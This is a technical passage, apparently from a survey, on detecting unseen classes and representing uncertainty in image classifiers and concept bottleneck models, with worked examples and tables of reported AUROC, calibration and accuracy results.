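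Photographs of unseen classes are much closer to the training data than multiplied noise and may need a different remedy. The CIFAR-10 classifier's largest probability averaged 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 classes. Hein and colleagues then trained a second version to give equal probabilities on noise, including noise adjusted to provoke high confidence. The average fell to 10% on ordinary noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%, and the AUROC went from 86% to 85%.

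A likely reason is that unseen classes share features with known ones. A leopard has fur, whiskers and a cat's face, which were all good evidence for "tiger" when the alternatives were zebras and horses. A leopard photograph can therefore be close to the training data and receive a high tiger score, and training on noise doesn't remove the association between those features and "tiger".

### Scores computed from the class outputs

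The simplest detection scores use only the classifier's final outputs. Besides the largest probability and the entropy, researchers use the margin between the two largest probabilities and the energy score, which combines the raw scores before softmax normalises them:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy itself is the negative of this quantity. A higher *S* suggests a known class. The energy score can detect changes that softmax cancels. It is 2.41 for the blurred tiger, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and −2.59 for the leopard, with raw scores of −3, −4 and −5. The largest probability is 66.5% and the entropy is 0.83 for both animals, so neither measure distinguishes them.

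The energy score works only if unseen classes lower the raw scores. If the leopard's features match the tiger's well enough to give the leopard scores of 4, 1 and 0, its energy score is 4.07, so it looks more familiar than the blurred tiger. The largest probability also fails here, rising to 94%.

Temperature scaling was designed to improve calibration, but with more than two classes it can also change how inputs rank by their largest probability. Galil and colleagues found that scaling usually improved this ranking on known classes, by placing correct predictions above wrong ones more often.

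### Scores computed from internal features

A typical image network summarises the photograph in a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, from which the final layer computes the raw scores. The final layer keeps only what helps to separate the known classes. An unseen animal might be unusual in a direction that does not affect the choice between tiger, zebra and horse, so the feature vector can show that the animal is unusual when the outputs do not.

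The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector φ(*x*) lies from the average $\mu_c$ of each known class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes the spread of the training features around their class averages. The detection score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance from a photograph's features to any class average. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, and the tiger average is (0, 0). A photograph at (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary for a tiger. A photograph at (0, 2) is closer in plain distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16 because tigers rarely vary that much in the second feature.

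Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an image's feature vector to the *k*-th closest feature vector among the training images. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the developer has to store training features and choose *k*. Both distances also work on concept vectors, where each coordinate stands for a named concept.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) provide some evidence that unseen classes disturb these features. They gave two ImageNet networks pictures of cats, dogs and cars, which the networks had learned, and of microscope slides and rangoli (South Asian floor patterns), which are not ImageNet classes. For each subject, they averaged the activation patterns of 100 images and measured how much each image's pattern differed from that average. The differences were much larger for rangoli and microscope slides than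 for the familiar subjects, and the networks assigned the unfamiliar images to many unrelated labels.

Distance in feature space can also increase when conditions change but the class stays the same. Photographs of Turkish roads were further from an average of Indian road photographs than other Indian road photographs were. Sleeping and standing cats, however, gave nearly identical results. A large distance therefore does not necessarily mean that a class is unseen, and which changes produce one depends on what the network has learned to represent.

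### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several networks and check whether they agree. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose two networks classify an image as a tiger or a zebra. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

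The first case suggests epistemic uncertainty, since the training data did not determine the answer and each network generalized differently. The second suggests that the image is ambiguous. Disagreement should therefore identify unseen classes better than total entropy does, provided that the networks generalize differently. If every network relies on fur and whiskers, they may all assign a leopard a 95% probability of being a tiger, and the disagreement is again zero.

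Early evaluations of such methods mostly focused on known classes under changed conditions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods for estimating uncertainty when the inputs differ from the training data. They examined the effect on accuracy and calibration, which are informative for known classes but not for unseen ones.

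### How well the scores detect unseen classes

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared detection scores on 11 public ImageNet networks and on six types of network that they trained on CIFAR-100, three times each. For ImageNet, two image collections served as near-OOD inputs and three as far-OOD inputs, including close-up textures. For CIFAR-100, the near inputs came from CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, and the far ones from digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The average AUROCs, in percent, were:

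| Score | Computed from | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | Outputs | 77.2 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Energy | Outputs | 71.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| GEN, a variant of entropy* | Outputs | 79.9 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance* | Features | 76.1 | 89.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 79.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 |
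| VarRatio | Features | 82.0 | 93.8 | 76.5 | 82.8 |

For the two scores marked with an asterisk, Lee and Kang chose a constant that gave the best result on the test images, so those figures are optimistic. The Mahalanobis version first scales every feature vector to the same length.

VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, is the logarithm of the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all the classes. An image of a known class should be close to one class and far from the others, which makes the variance large and the score low. For example, distances of 1, 9 and 11 give a score of −2.93. An image about equally far from every class, with distances of 6, 7 and 8, scores 2.20, which suggests much more strongly that its class is unseen.

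Internal features help mainly with far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance beats the largest probability by seven points on far inputs but by less than three on near ones. On CIFAR-100, it is almost three points worse than the largest probability on near inputs. Even VarRatio, the best score for near inputs on ImageNet, has an FPR95 of 60% on them. This leaves plenty of room for an interpretable model to improve on black boxes when unseen classes resemble known ones.

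The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. Across the 11 ImageNet networks, the average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% for the energy score and from 72.0% to 94.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Galil and colleagues compared 484 ImageNet classifiers and also found that the architecture and training method affect the detection of unseen classes. Vision transformers detected them best, and distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved detection more than other training methods did.

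Lee and Kang's main finding is that detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar images do worse on unfamiliar collections left out of their training. They fitted a linear detector to the ImageNet networks' features using half of an unfamiliar collection, and it reached an AUROC of 98.9% on the other half. When they fitted it only on the other unfamiliar collections, the AUROC fell to 91.7% and the FPR95 rose from 5% to 35%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% that VarRatio reached without any fitting.

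The detector had largely learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection caused no such inflation, so the risk comes from more flexible fitting. The withheld collection is the realistic case for a clinic, because nobody can supply examples of a disease that has not yet appeared.

### Plant diseases in the laboratory and the field

The same scores can do much worse outside a standard benchmark, as a study of plant diseases shows. In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a network on laboratory photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. The network learned 21 categories, each a combination of a crop and a disease or healthy state. They then tested it on a second collection of leaf images, from the internet and from fields, with about 2,080 images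 of the 21 known categories and 490 images of seven unseen ones.

The results for detecting the unseen categories, averaged over ten ways of setting aside field images for calibration, were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin between the two largest probabilities | 56.6% |
| Largest probability | 58.3% |
| Energy | 60.7% |
| Entropy | 61.0% |

All four perform closer to guessing than to a useful detector. With a threshold of 0.70 on the largest probability, the classifier rejected 46% of the unseen-class images but also 38% of the known-class ones.

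These figures reflect both the unseen classes and a change in image conditions. The network was trained on laboratory images, but the test images for both known and unseen classes came from outside the laboratory. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 99.7% in the laboratory to 32.1% in the field, while the largest predicted probability still averaged 80%. In one case, the network mistook one corn disease for another with 99.99998% confidence.

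Because both groups were tested under similar conditions, a detector cannot succeed merely by telling field photographs from laboratory ones. But the network misclassified about two thirds of the known-class images. A low score on one of those images is a sensible warning, yet it lowers the AUROC. An AUROC of 61% therefore measures how well a classifier detects unseen diseases when it no longer recognises most of the known ones. Xiang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of unseen classes by testing the network on the laboratory categories they had left out of training.

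Better features improved the detection of unseen classes more than a better score did. Xiang and colleagues kept the features of several pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new final layer on the laboratory images. With the energy score, the AUROC was 67.6% for the same type of network as before and 76.4% for DINOv2, a network that learned its features from unlabelled images. However, the pretraining images may have included the diseases in question.

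Xiang and colleagues also measured disagreement among five networks, the original and four copies that continued training on different samples of the laboratory images. Surprisingly, the average disagreement was lower on unseen categories (0.0184) than on known ones (0.0205). As a detection score, disagreement had an AUROC of 39.7%, so flagging the images with the *least* disagreement would have worked better. The copies probably inherited the same mistakes because they all started from the original network. Xiang and colleagues suggest that low accuracy on known diseases may also have obscured the signal. Five networks trained fully independently might do better.

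After temperature scaling on a small set of field images, the group of five had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 on the known classes, compared with 0.365 for the single network. Yet when it answered only the roughly 80% of known-class images on which it was most confident, it got 66% of them wrong, slightly more than the single network's 64%. Averaging brought the stated probabilities much closer to the actual accuracy, but it did not make the classifier any better at choosing which cases to leave to a person.

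### Reading concepts from a trained black box

None of these scores shows what is unusual about an image. A CBM provides concept values for that purpose, but researchers have also extracted concepts from networks that have no concept layer. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* by Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), an early example, explains the decisions of existing detectors. It looks for a set of concepts that is sufficient to reproduce a detector's decisions and whose values differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. More recent methods use concepts to compute the score itself.

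In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can measure how well an image matches any phrase, so it normally classifies a photograph by comparing it with the class names. Nguyen and colleagues also compared each photograph with descriptions such as "humps on back" for a camel. A language model wrote the descriptions for some image collections, and those for the others came from an existing list.

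The ORCA method gives each class *K* concepts, ranks the concepts of all classes by how well they match the image, and uses the top *K* to classify it. The simpler version predicts the class with the most concepts among the top *K*, and the confidence is that class's share of them. For example, if each class has four concepts and the top four for a photograph are three of the tiger's and one of the zebra's, the prediction is "tiger" with a confidence of 0.75.

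A second version gives more weight to higher ranks. For four concepts, the weights are 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, so the confidence in "tiger" is 0.86 if the zebra concept ranks last and 0.66 if it ranks first. A user can also see which concept was out of place. In one of the paper's examples, a standard classifier confidently mistakes a ship beside a road for a car. ORCA's top concepts include "four wheels" from the car class and "trailer" from the truck class, and this mixture lowers the confidence.

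The gains in detecting errors were modest. On ImageNet, the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 80.9% for the weighted version of ORCA, compared with 79.4% for the largest probability from class names alone. On satellite images of land use, it was 77.6% compared with 76.4%. The FPR95, here the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones, improved more on the satellite images, from 80% to 71%. However, ORCA also changes the predictions. Its accuracy on the satellite images was 50%, compared with 41% for class names, so the two methods had different errors to detect.

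Nguyen and colleagues tested only errors on known classes, but ORCA has a weakness that could matter more for unseen ones. It uses only the order of the concepts, so lowering every match score by the same amount doesn't change its confidence. If a photograph matches none of the descriptions well but its four best matches all belong to the tiger class, the confidence is still 1. Softmax confidence also stays the same when all the raw scores drop by the same amount.

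Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, did test unseen classes. They started with ordinary medical image classifiers and trained a sparse autoencoder on each one's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of many learned directions, of which only a few are active for any one image. Such directions often correspond to recognisable visual patterns. The method then works as follows:

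1. For each known class, find the 20 directions that are most active on its training images, add them together and scale the sum to length one. The result is the class's concept vector. (Unlike the concept vector of a CBM, it describes a class rather than an image.)
2. Classify the new image as usual.
3. Add a multiple of the predicted class's concept vector to the image's activations in the last layer, and recompute the raw score of that class.
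4. Flag the image if the score rises by more than a threshold.

Adding more of a class's typical features to an image that already has them should raise its score for that class only slightly, because the network rescales its activations before computing the raw scores. As a simplified example, suppose the network scales a vector with two entries to length one and uses the first entry as the tiger score. If an image of a tiger has activations (4, 1), adding (1, 0) raises its score from 0.970 to 0.981. The same addition raises the score of an unfamiliar animal with activations (1, 4) much more, from 0.243 to 0.447.

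The tests withheld entire classes from the training of the classifier. In the endoscopy collection, the known classes were three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract and the other five classes were unseen. In the retinal scans, the classifier knew healthy eyes and one disease, and two other conditions were unseen. In the tissue images, the unseen classes were two types of tissue associated with cancer. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

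| Score | Endoscopy | Retina | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 51.0 | 51.8 | 92.2 |
| Energy | 63.6 | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.1 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Concept perturbation | 79.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

The perturbation test had the highest AUROC of 13 methods on the retinal and tissue images. On the tissue images it led the next best method by only 0.6 points, and the results don't show how much scores vary between repeated runs. On endoscopy it was 4.5 points behind the Mahalanobis distance and sensitive to its settings. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 2,400 images, compared with more than 60,000 for each of the other two datasets. That is a serious limitation for rare diseases, where training images are scarce.

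It is also uncertain how much the concepts contribute. Chhetri and colleagues varied the number of directions and the strength of the push, but they did not try the same push towards another target, such as the average activation of the predicted class. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the perturbation rather than from the concepts. The evidence that the directions are meaningful comes from a clinical expert who, without knowing the labels, looked at images that strongly activated the same direction. The expert identified common features, such as the opening of the pylorus, and noticed when an unfamiliar image lacked them. But the score combines 20 directions, so a doctor cannot tell from a high value which feature is missing.

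### Whether concepts still need to be built in

These methods weaken one argument for CBMs, that concepts can help detect unseen classes only if the model has a concept layer. Chhetri and colleagues obtained good results on two of three collections without concept annotations or changes to the classifier. Their approach also avoids the loss of accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured on birds. Neither Chhetri and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues compared their methods with a CBM, so a CBM might still detect more unseen classes.

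Building concepts into a classifier is easier to justify when a person has to act on them. The label head of a CBM receives only the concept vector, so a doctor who corrects a value changes what the diagnosis is based on. In a black box, the concepts a researcher extracts may account for only part of the prediction, and the rest of the activations can keep the class score high after a correction. A sparse autoencoder's directions also have no names until someone inspects them, and some may not match anything a doctor would recognise. ORCA is an intermediate case, since it predicts the class from named concepts, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a variant of concept-based models.

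Because a black-box classifier can make predictions without relying on concepts, it can be confident in a class even when the features typical of that class are almost inactive, as in Chhetri and colleagues' examples. This mismatch is a warning sign. In a CBM, a confident prediction must have support somewhere in the concept vector, so if the stripe detector mistakes a leopard's spots for stripes, there is no such mismatch.

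## How doubt about concepts reaches the class prediction

A CBM's class probabilities reflect doubt about a concept only if the step from the concept detector to the label head preserves that doubt. Developers can build this step in three ways, and the choice can change the probability of "zebra" for the same photograph from 96% to 50%. Even a head that fully accounts for doubtful concepts can make a high-confidence prediction for an animal from an unseen class, because the animal's concepts may be clear.

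### Three ways to pass concepts on

Suppose a CBM has three classes (zebra, horse and tiger) and two concepts, stripes (*s*) and hooves (*h*). The values run from −1, for a concept that is certainly absent, to 1, for one that is certainly present, so a probability *p* becomes 2*p* − 1. The label head computes these raw scores:

$$z_{\text{zebra}} = 2(s + h), \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = 2(h - s), \qquad z_{\text{tiger}} = 2(s - h)$$

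A clear photograph of a zebra has the concept vector (1, 1) and the scores 4, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into a 96.5% probability for zebra. Clear photographs of a horse, with vector (−1, 1), and a tiger, with vector (1, −1), each get 98% for the right class.

Now suppose an animal stands in tall grass. Its hooves are visible, but the detector gives stripes a probability of only 0.51.

- Rounding turns 0.51 into 1, so the head receives (1, 1) and gives zebra 96.5%. A stripes probability of 0.49 would have produced 98% for horse.
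- Passing the probability gives the head (0.02, 1). It answers 51.5% zebra, 47.5% horse and 0.9% tiger.
- Averaging runs the head once for each possible concept vector and weights each answer by the probability of that vector. The probability of zebra is 0.51 × 96.5% + 0.49 × 1.8%, or 50.1%.

In symbols, with **c** for a vector of present and absent concepts, the average is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

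Passing the probability and averaging nearly agree in this case, but they can differ substantially. Here are the probabilities of zebra for a hoofed animal at two levels of doubt:

| | Stripes 51% likely | Stripes 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Passing the probability | 51.5% | 90.2% |
| Averaging | 50.1% | 77.5% |

If the detector is calibrated, one in five animals in the right-hand column has no stripes and is probably a horse, so 77.5% is about right and 90.2% is overconfident. The overconfidence arises because the head computes one prediction for an average animal, with 80% of its stripes, instead of averaging its predictions for striped and unstriped animals. Softmax is not linear, so the two results differ.

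A "soft" CBM passes probabilities or raw concept scores to the head, but the term "hard" CBM covers both models that round each concept to present or absent and models that average over the possible concept vectors. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call their model hard because the head accepts only present or absent concepts, and they then average over the possible vectors. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the same model as using binarised concept predictions, which a reader could easily take to mean rounding.

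### What averaging assumes

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, derive the averaging formula from two assumptions. One is that the image gives no further information about the class once the concepts are known, which allows the head to work from **c** alone. This fails when the list of concepts is incomplete. The other is that the concepts are independent given the image, which makes the probability of a whole vector the product of the separate concept probabilities:

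$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x)$$

Joren and colleagues also require that the head be trained on the true concepts and that both parts produce calibrated probabilities. A head trained on soft values may never have received a vector of only zeros and ones, so its predictions for such vectors could be unreliable.

The sum has four terms with two concepts, 131,072 with the 17 concepts that Joren and colleagues used for skin lesions, and more than 10³³ with the 112 bird concepts. For long lists of concepts, they suggest sampling concept vectors and averaging the head's outputs. With 100 independent vectors, the standard error of each class probability is at most five percentage points.

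Independence given the image means that, for this photograph, finding out whether the animal has stripes would not change the probability that it has hooves. Stripes and hooves can still be related among animals in general. If both are in plain view, the assumption does no harm, because the photograph already shows that the animal has them.

Assuming that concepts are independent does matter when something hides part of the animal. Suppose a photograph shows either a horse or a tiger, with equal probability. Stripes and hooves then each have a probability of 50%, but the animal has exactly one of them. Under independence, each of the four combinations gets 25%, including both and neither. The averaged prediction is 25% zebra and 37% each for horse and tiger, whereas the correct calculation gives zebra only 2%. The combination "no stripes and no hooves" also gets 25%, although it belongs to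 no known class and nothing in the photograph supports it.

The same problem has caused a dispute in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light. A model may be unsure whether the light is red or green but certain that it is not both. Separate probabilities for red and green cannot express this belief. If training penalises "both", one of the two probabilities must fall to zero, so the model becomes certain that one particular light is off without evidence about which one it is.

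In a later experiment, reported in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained networks on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, using only labels for whether the two digits differed. All 20 networks learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Since the labels fit both readings, a well-calibrated model would give each a probability of 50%. A model that treats the digits as independent cannot do this and still solve the task. It would have to give each digit a 50% chance of being a 1, and so each of the four possible pairs a probability of 25%, which makes "same" and "different" equally likely. A network without the independence assumption, trained with a suitable loss, learned to split its probability between the two readings.

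An ordinary CBM is less likely to learn swapped concepts because its training images have concept labels, which van Krieken and colleagues describe as the most reliable remedy. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that independence is a modelling choice, and that these results apply only to models that assume independence.

Assuming that concepts are independent is a poor choice for birds. Koh and colleagues' cleaned labels give every bird of a species the same 112 values, so uncertainty between two species is uncertainty between two complete lists of values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares an independent model with one that allows concepts to depend on each other. The two were almost equally accurate on individual concepts (95.2% and 96.1%), but their average log-likelihoods imply that the independent model gave the correct list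 of 112 values a typical probability of about 6 in 100 million, compared with 30% for the other model. Species accuracy was also higher with the dependent model, at 72.4% compared with 67.3%.

### Two kinds of doubt with the same entropy

Suppose the classifier of zebras, horses and tigers receives a leopard and correctly predicts no stripes and no hooves. At (−1, −1) the raw scores are −4 for zebra and 0 for both horse and tiger. Softmax gives horse and tiger 49.5% each, and the entropy is 0.74 nats out of a possible 1.10. Horse and tiger tie because the leopard shares its lack of stripes with horses and its lack of hooves with tigers, so the 49.5% for horse does not mean that the leopard looks half like a horse.

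A hoofed animal whose stripes are completely unclear, at (0, 1), also gets an entropy of 0.74 if the head receives the probabilities, with zebra and horse at 49.5% each. No function of the sorted class probabilities, such as entropy, the largest probability or the margin, can distinguish this animal from the leopard. The concept values can, because the hoofed animal's stripe value is doubtful while all the leopard's values are clear. This matters to a reviewer because a sharper photograph would probably settle whether the hoofed animal is a zebra or a horse, but would only confirm that the leopard has neither stripes nor hooves.

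Averaging the head's answers to different concept vectors allows a developer to measure the difference, because the disagreement measure for several networks also works for these answers. For the hoofed animal, the head gives 96.5% zebra if there are stripes and 98% horse if there are none. The two answers have an average entropy of 0.14, while their average has an entropy of 0.74, so doubt about the stripes accounts for 0.60. For the leopard, there is only one possible vector, so the disagreement is zero and all 0.74 of the entropy comes from the head.

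Entropy does not distinguish an okapi, a striped-legged relative of the giraffe, from a real zebra if the detector outputs (1, 1) for both. The head then gives zebra 96.5% for each, with an entropy of 0.18. The concept values do not help either, because both animals have stripes and hooves. A longer list that included body colour or the shape of the animal's head might separate them. The tall-grass animal with a stripes probability of 0.51 also gets 96.5% after rounding, but its uncertainty was present in the detector's output, and passing the probability to the head would have preserved it.

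The leopard's high entropy is partly luck. A head that uses −4*h* as the tiger score, instead of 2(*s* − *h*), treats only the lack of hooves as evidence for a tiger. This head gives 98% to the right class for every clear zebra, horse and tiger, so it fits the known classes at least as well as the original. But it also gives the leopard a 98% probability of being a tiger. Training on the three known classes never tests the head at (−1, −1), so it does little to determine whether the head will produce a tie or a confident mistake there.

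There are four combinations of clear or unclear concepts with familiar or unfamiliar patterns, where a pattern is familiar if a known class has it. With the original head, the entropies are:

| Concepts | Animal's true pattern | Example | Entropy, passing probabilities | Entropy, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Familiar | Zebra, or okapi read as (1, 1) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Unclear | Familiar | Hoofed animal with unclear stripes, (0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
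| Clear | Unfamiliar | Leopard, (−1, −1) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Unclear | Unfamiliar | Leopard whose spots might be stripes, (0, −1) | 0.18 | 0.63 |

For the leopard with an unclear coat, passing the probabilities gives 96.5% for tiger. This prediction is as confident as the one for a clear zebra, even though the detector gives stripes a probability of 50% and the leopard belongs to no known class. Averaging lowers tiger to 74%, because half of the weight goes to the head's prediction for an animal with neither stripes nor hooves, which is split between classes. With the alternative head, averaging gives 98% for tiger, because that head predicts tiger with or without stripes.

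Class entropy therefore works best for unclear concepts whose possible values point to different known classes. It can catch an unfamiliar pattern only if the head's weights happen to produce a tie. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, warn that a logistic regression head outputs a label even when the concepts are very uncertain, and they instead measure the distance from the concept vector to a typical pattern for each class. The clear leopard's distance from the known patterns doesn't depend on which head the model uses.

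### Experiments with rounded, soft and averaged concepts

Passing probabilities is a simple way to preserve doubt, but the probabilities also contain much other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were always absent, so the head should have had to guess, but it was right 69% of the time.

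The detector had learned its concepts without any information about odd and even. But a concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and the head learned to use small differences among low probabilities. This leakage makes it hard to interpret a soft value as doubt.

The following year, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the doubt and remove the leakage. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but Lockhart and colleagues kept it on and ran the concept detector repeatedly on each input. They then rounded the concept values in every run and averaged the results. A concept detected in seven of ten runs got a value of 0.7. When the detector is sure, every run gives the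 same answer and the average is exactly 0 or 1, which removes the small differences that carry leaked information.

They tested the idea on points in a plane, grouped into four clusters with one concept and two classes, and on handwritten digits. The head found the three training examples with the most similar concept values and took a vote among their classes. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

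| Dataset | Rounded | Soft | Dropout, rounded | Dropout, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to class | 49.5 | 85.6 | 49.7 | 83.7 |
| Concept always absent | 47.4 | 98.1 | 48.7 | 97.9 |
| Slight doubt in one class | 48.6 | 99.5 | 59.5 | 99.8 |
| Concept undeterminable in one class | 51.9 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Odd or even, no 3s or 4s | 50.5 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 64.9 |
| Odd or even, all digits | 59.6 | 64.2 | 59.8 | 62.7 |

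In the first two datasets and the digits without 3s and 4s, concept values that encode only the concepts should give only chance accuracy. Rounded values and averages of rounded values did so, but soft values leaked extra information and raised accuracy above chance. With all digits, a perfect detector of 3s and 4s would give about 60% accuracy, since it determines the class in a fifth of cases and leaves the rest to chance. The models with rounded values came close to 60%, and those with soft values exceeded it.

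In the fourth dataset, the clusters overlap in one class, so nobody could determine the concept there, and doubt about the concept is the evidence for that class. Rounding discards this evidence, so the head can only guess. Averaging rounded values recovered almost all of the evidence, but it recovered much less on the dataset with slight doubt. The soft model's 99.5% does not measure how much doubt could be recovered, because soft values also carry leakage.

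Lockhart and colleagues averaged the concept values and gave the head one vector, which differs from averaging the head's predictions. The averaging formula would also have failed on the fourth dataset, because each concept value is about equally common in both classes. A head trained on true concepts therefore predicts 50% for either value, and any average of those predictions is 50%. The formula assumes that only the true concept matters, not how hard it was to detect, which could discard useful information about an unseen class. If a stripe detector works well on tigers and zebras but is uncertain about a leopard's spots, that uncertainty is a sign that the animal is neither.

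These were small, artificial tests of accuracy on known classes. Joren and colleagues used real photographs and compared averaging with a baseline that has the same concept detectors and head but does not carry the doubt about the concepts forward. They asked what share of cases each model could decide by itself. The table gives this coverage, in percent, before any help from a person, at a threshold that would guarantee at least 90% accuracy for a calibrated model:

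| Task | CBM without averaging | CBM with averaging | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler or not | 74.0 | 87.3 | 100 |
| Flycatcher or not | 44.2 | 36.5 | 82.7 |
| Melanoma or not | 0 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Skin cancer or not | 0 | 36.6 | 0 |

Averaging raised coverage in three of the four tasks and lowered it for flycatchers. The two skin tasks used only 616 images, a fifth of them for testing, so the gains there come from a few dozen photographs. The black box gave predictions for more of the bird cases, which Joren and colleagues would expect when the concepts leave out information in the image.

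The choice between passing probabilities and averaging has had less effect on accuracy. On CUB, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.5% accuracy for a soft CBM, which passes probabilities, and 67.3% for one that averages. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 39.3% and 38.0%. A developer who wants class probabilities that reflect doubt about the concepts therefore gives up little accuracy by averaging.

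### Few studies compare the calibration of class predictions

Direct comparisons of class probabilities from CBMs and black boxes are scarce. One of the few is by Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, who reported Brier scores for the class predictions on artificial data, on AwA2 and on chest x-rays that either did or did not show an abnormality. Besides a jointly trained CBM, they tested a post hoc CBM, which predicts concepts from the internal activations of a trained black box and adds a new label head. The fourth model is a black box fine-tuned so that corrections to its concepts have more effect on its predictions. Lower scores are better:

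| | Artificial data | AwA2 | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.460 | 0.199 | 0.444 |
| Joint CBM | 0.410 | 0.234 | 0.427 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.285 | 0.170 | 0.301 |
| Fine-tuned black box | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.314 |

The joint CBM scored better than the black box on the artificial data and the x-rays but worse on AwA2, the animal dataset. The post hoc CBM had the best score or tied for it on all three, although its lead on AwA2 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. But the fine-tuned black box, which has no concept bottleneck, did about as well on the artificial data and the x-rays. Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned on validation data that the original network wasn't trained on, which may have corrected some of its overconfidence. The results therefore don't show that a bottleneck by itself makes class probabilities better calibrated.

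Brier scores also combine calibration with how well a model separates the classes. On the x-rays, the joint CBM had a better Brier score than the black box but was worse at ranking abnormal images above normal ones, with an AUROC of 76.5% against 78.9%. Every test image came from a known class, so the comparison doesn't show which model would be more uncertain about an image from an unseen class.

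More recent papers often measure the calibration of the concept predictions rather than of the final labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the Brier score and calibration error of each concept, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) also evaluates calibration on the concepts. Good concept calibration does not guarantee good class probabilities. Even if the stripe detector in the example is perfectly calibrated at 80%, a head that receives this value directly will still give 90% to "zebra".

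## Models that estimate uncertainty for each concept

A standard concept detector gives each concept a single probability, *c*. Any measure of uncertainty has to be calculated from *c*, usually as the variance, *c*(1 − *c*), which is zero when *c* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *c* is 0.5. Several newer models output a second number for each concept, which can change while the probability stays the same. Their developers have tested these numbers on covered, ambiguous or mislabelled examples of known classes, but not on unseen classes.

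### Why a probability of 0.5 is ambiguous

Like a class probability of 50%, a concept probability of 0.5 can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a stripe detector gives 0.5 to an animal whose flank is hidden by tall grass, and also to a leopard in full view, because the detector's raw score for the spotted coat happens to be zero. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second, but the Bernoulli variance is 0.25 in both.

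A model can separate the two cases if it represents a range of candidate values for the probability. Let *p* be the uncertain probability and *c* its average. The variance then has two parts:

$$c(1-c) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

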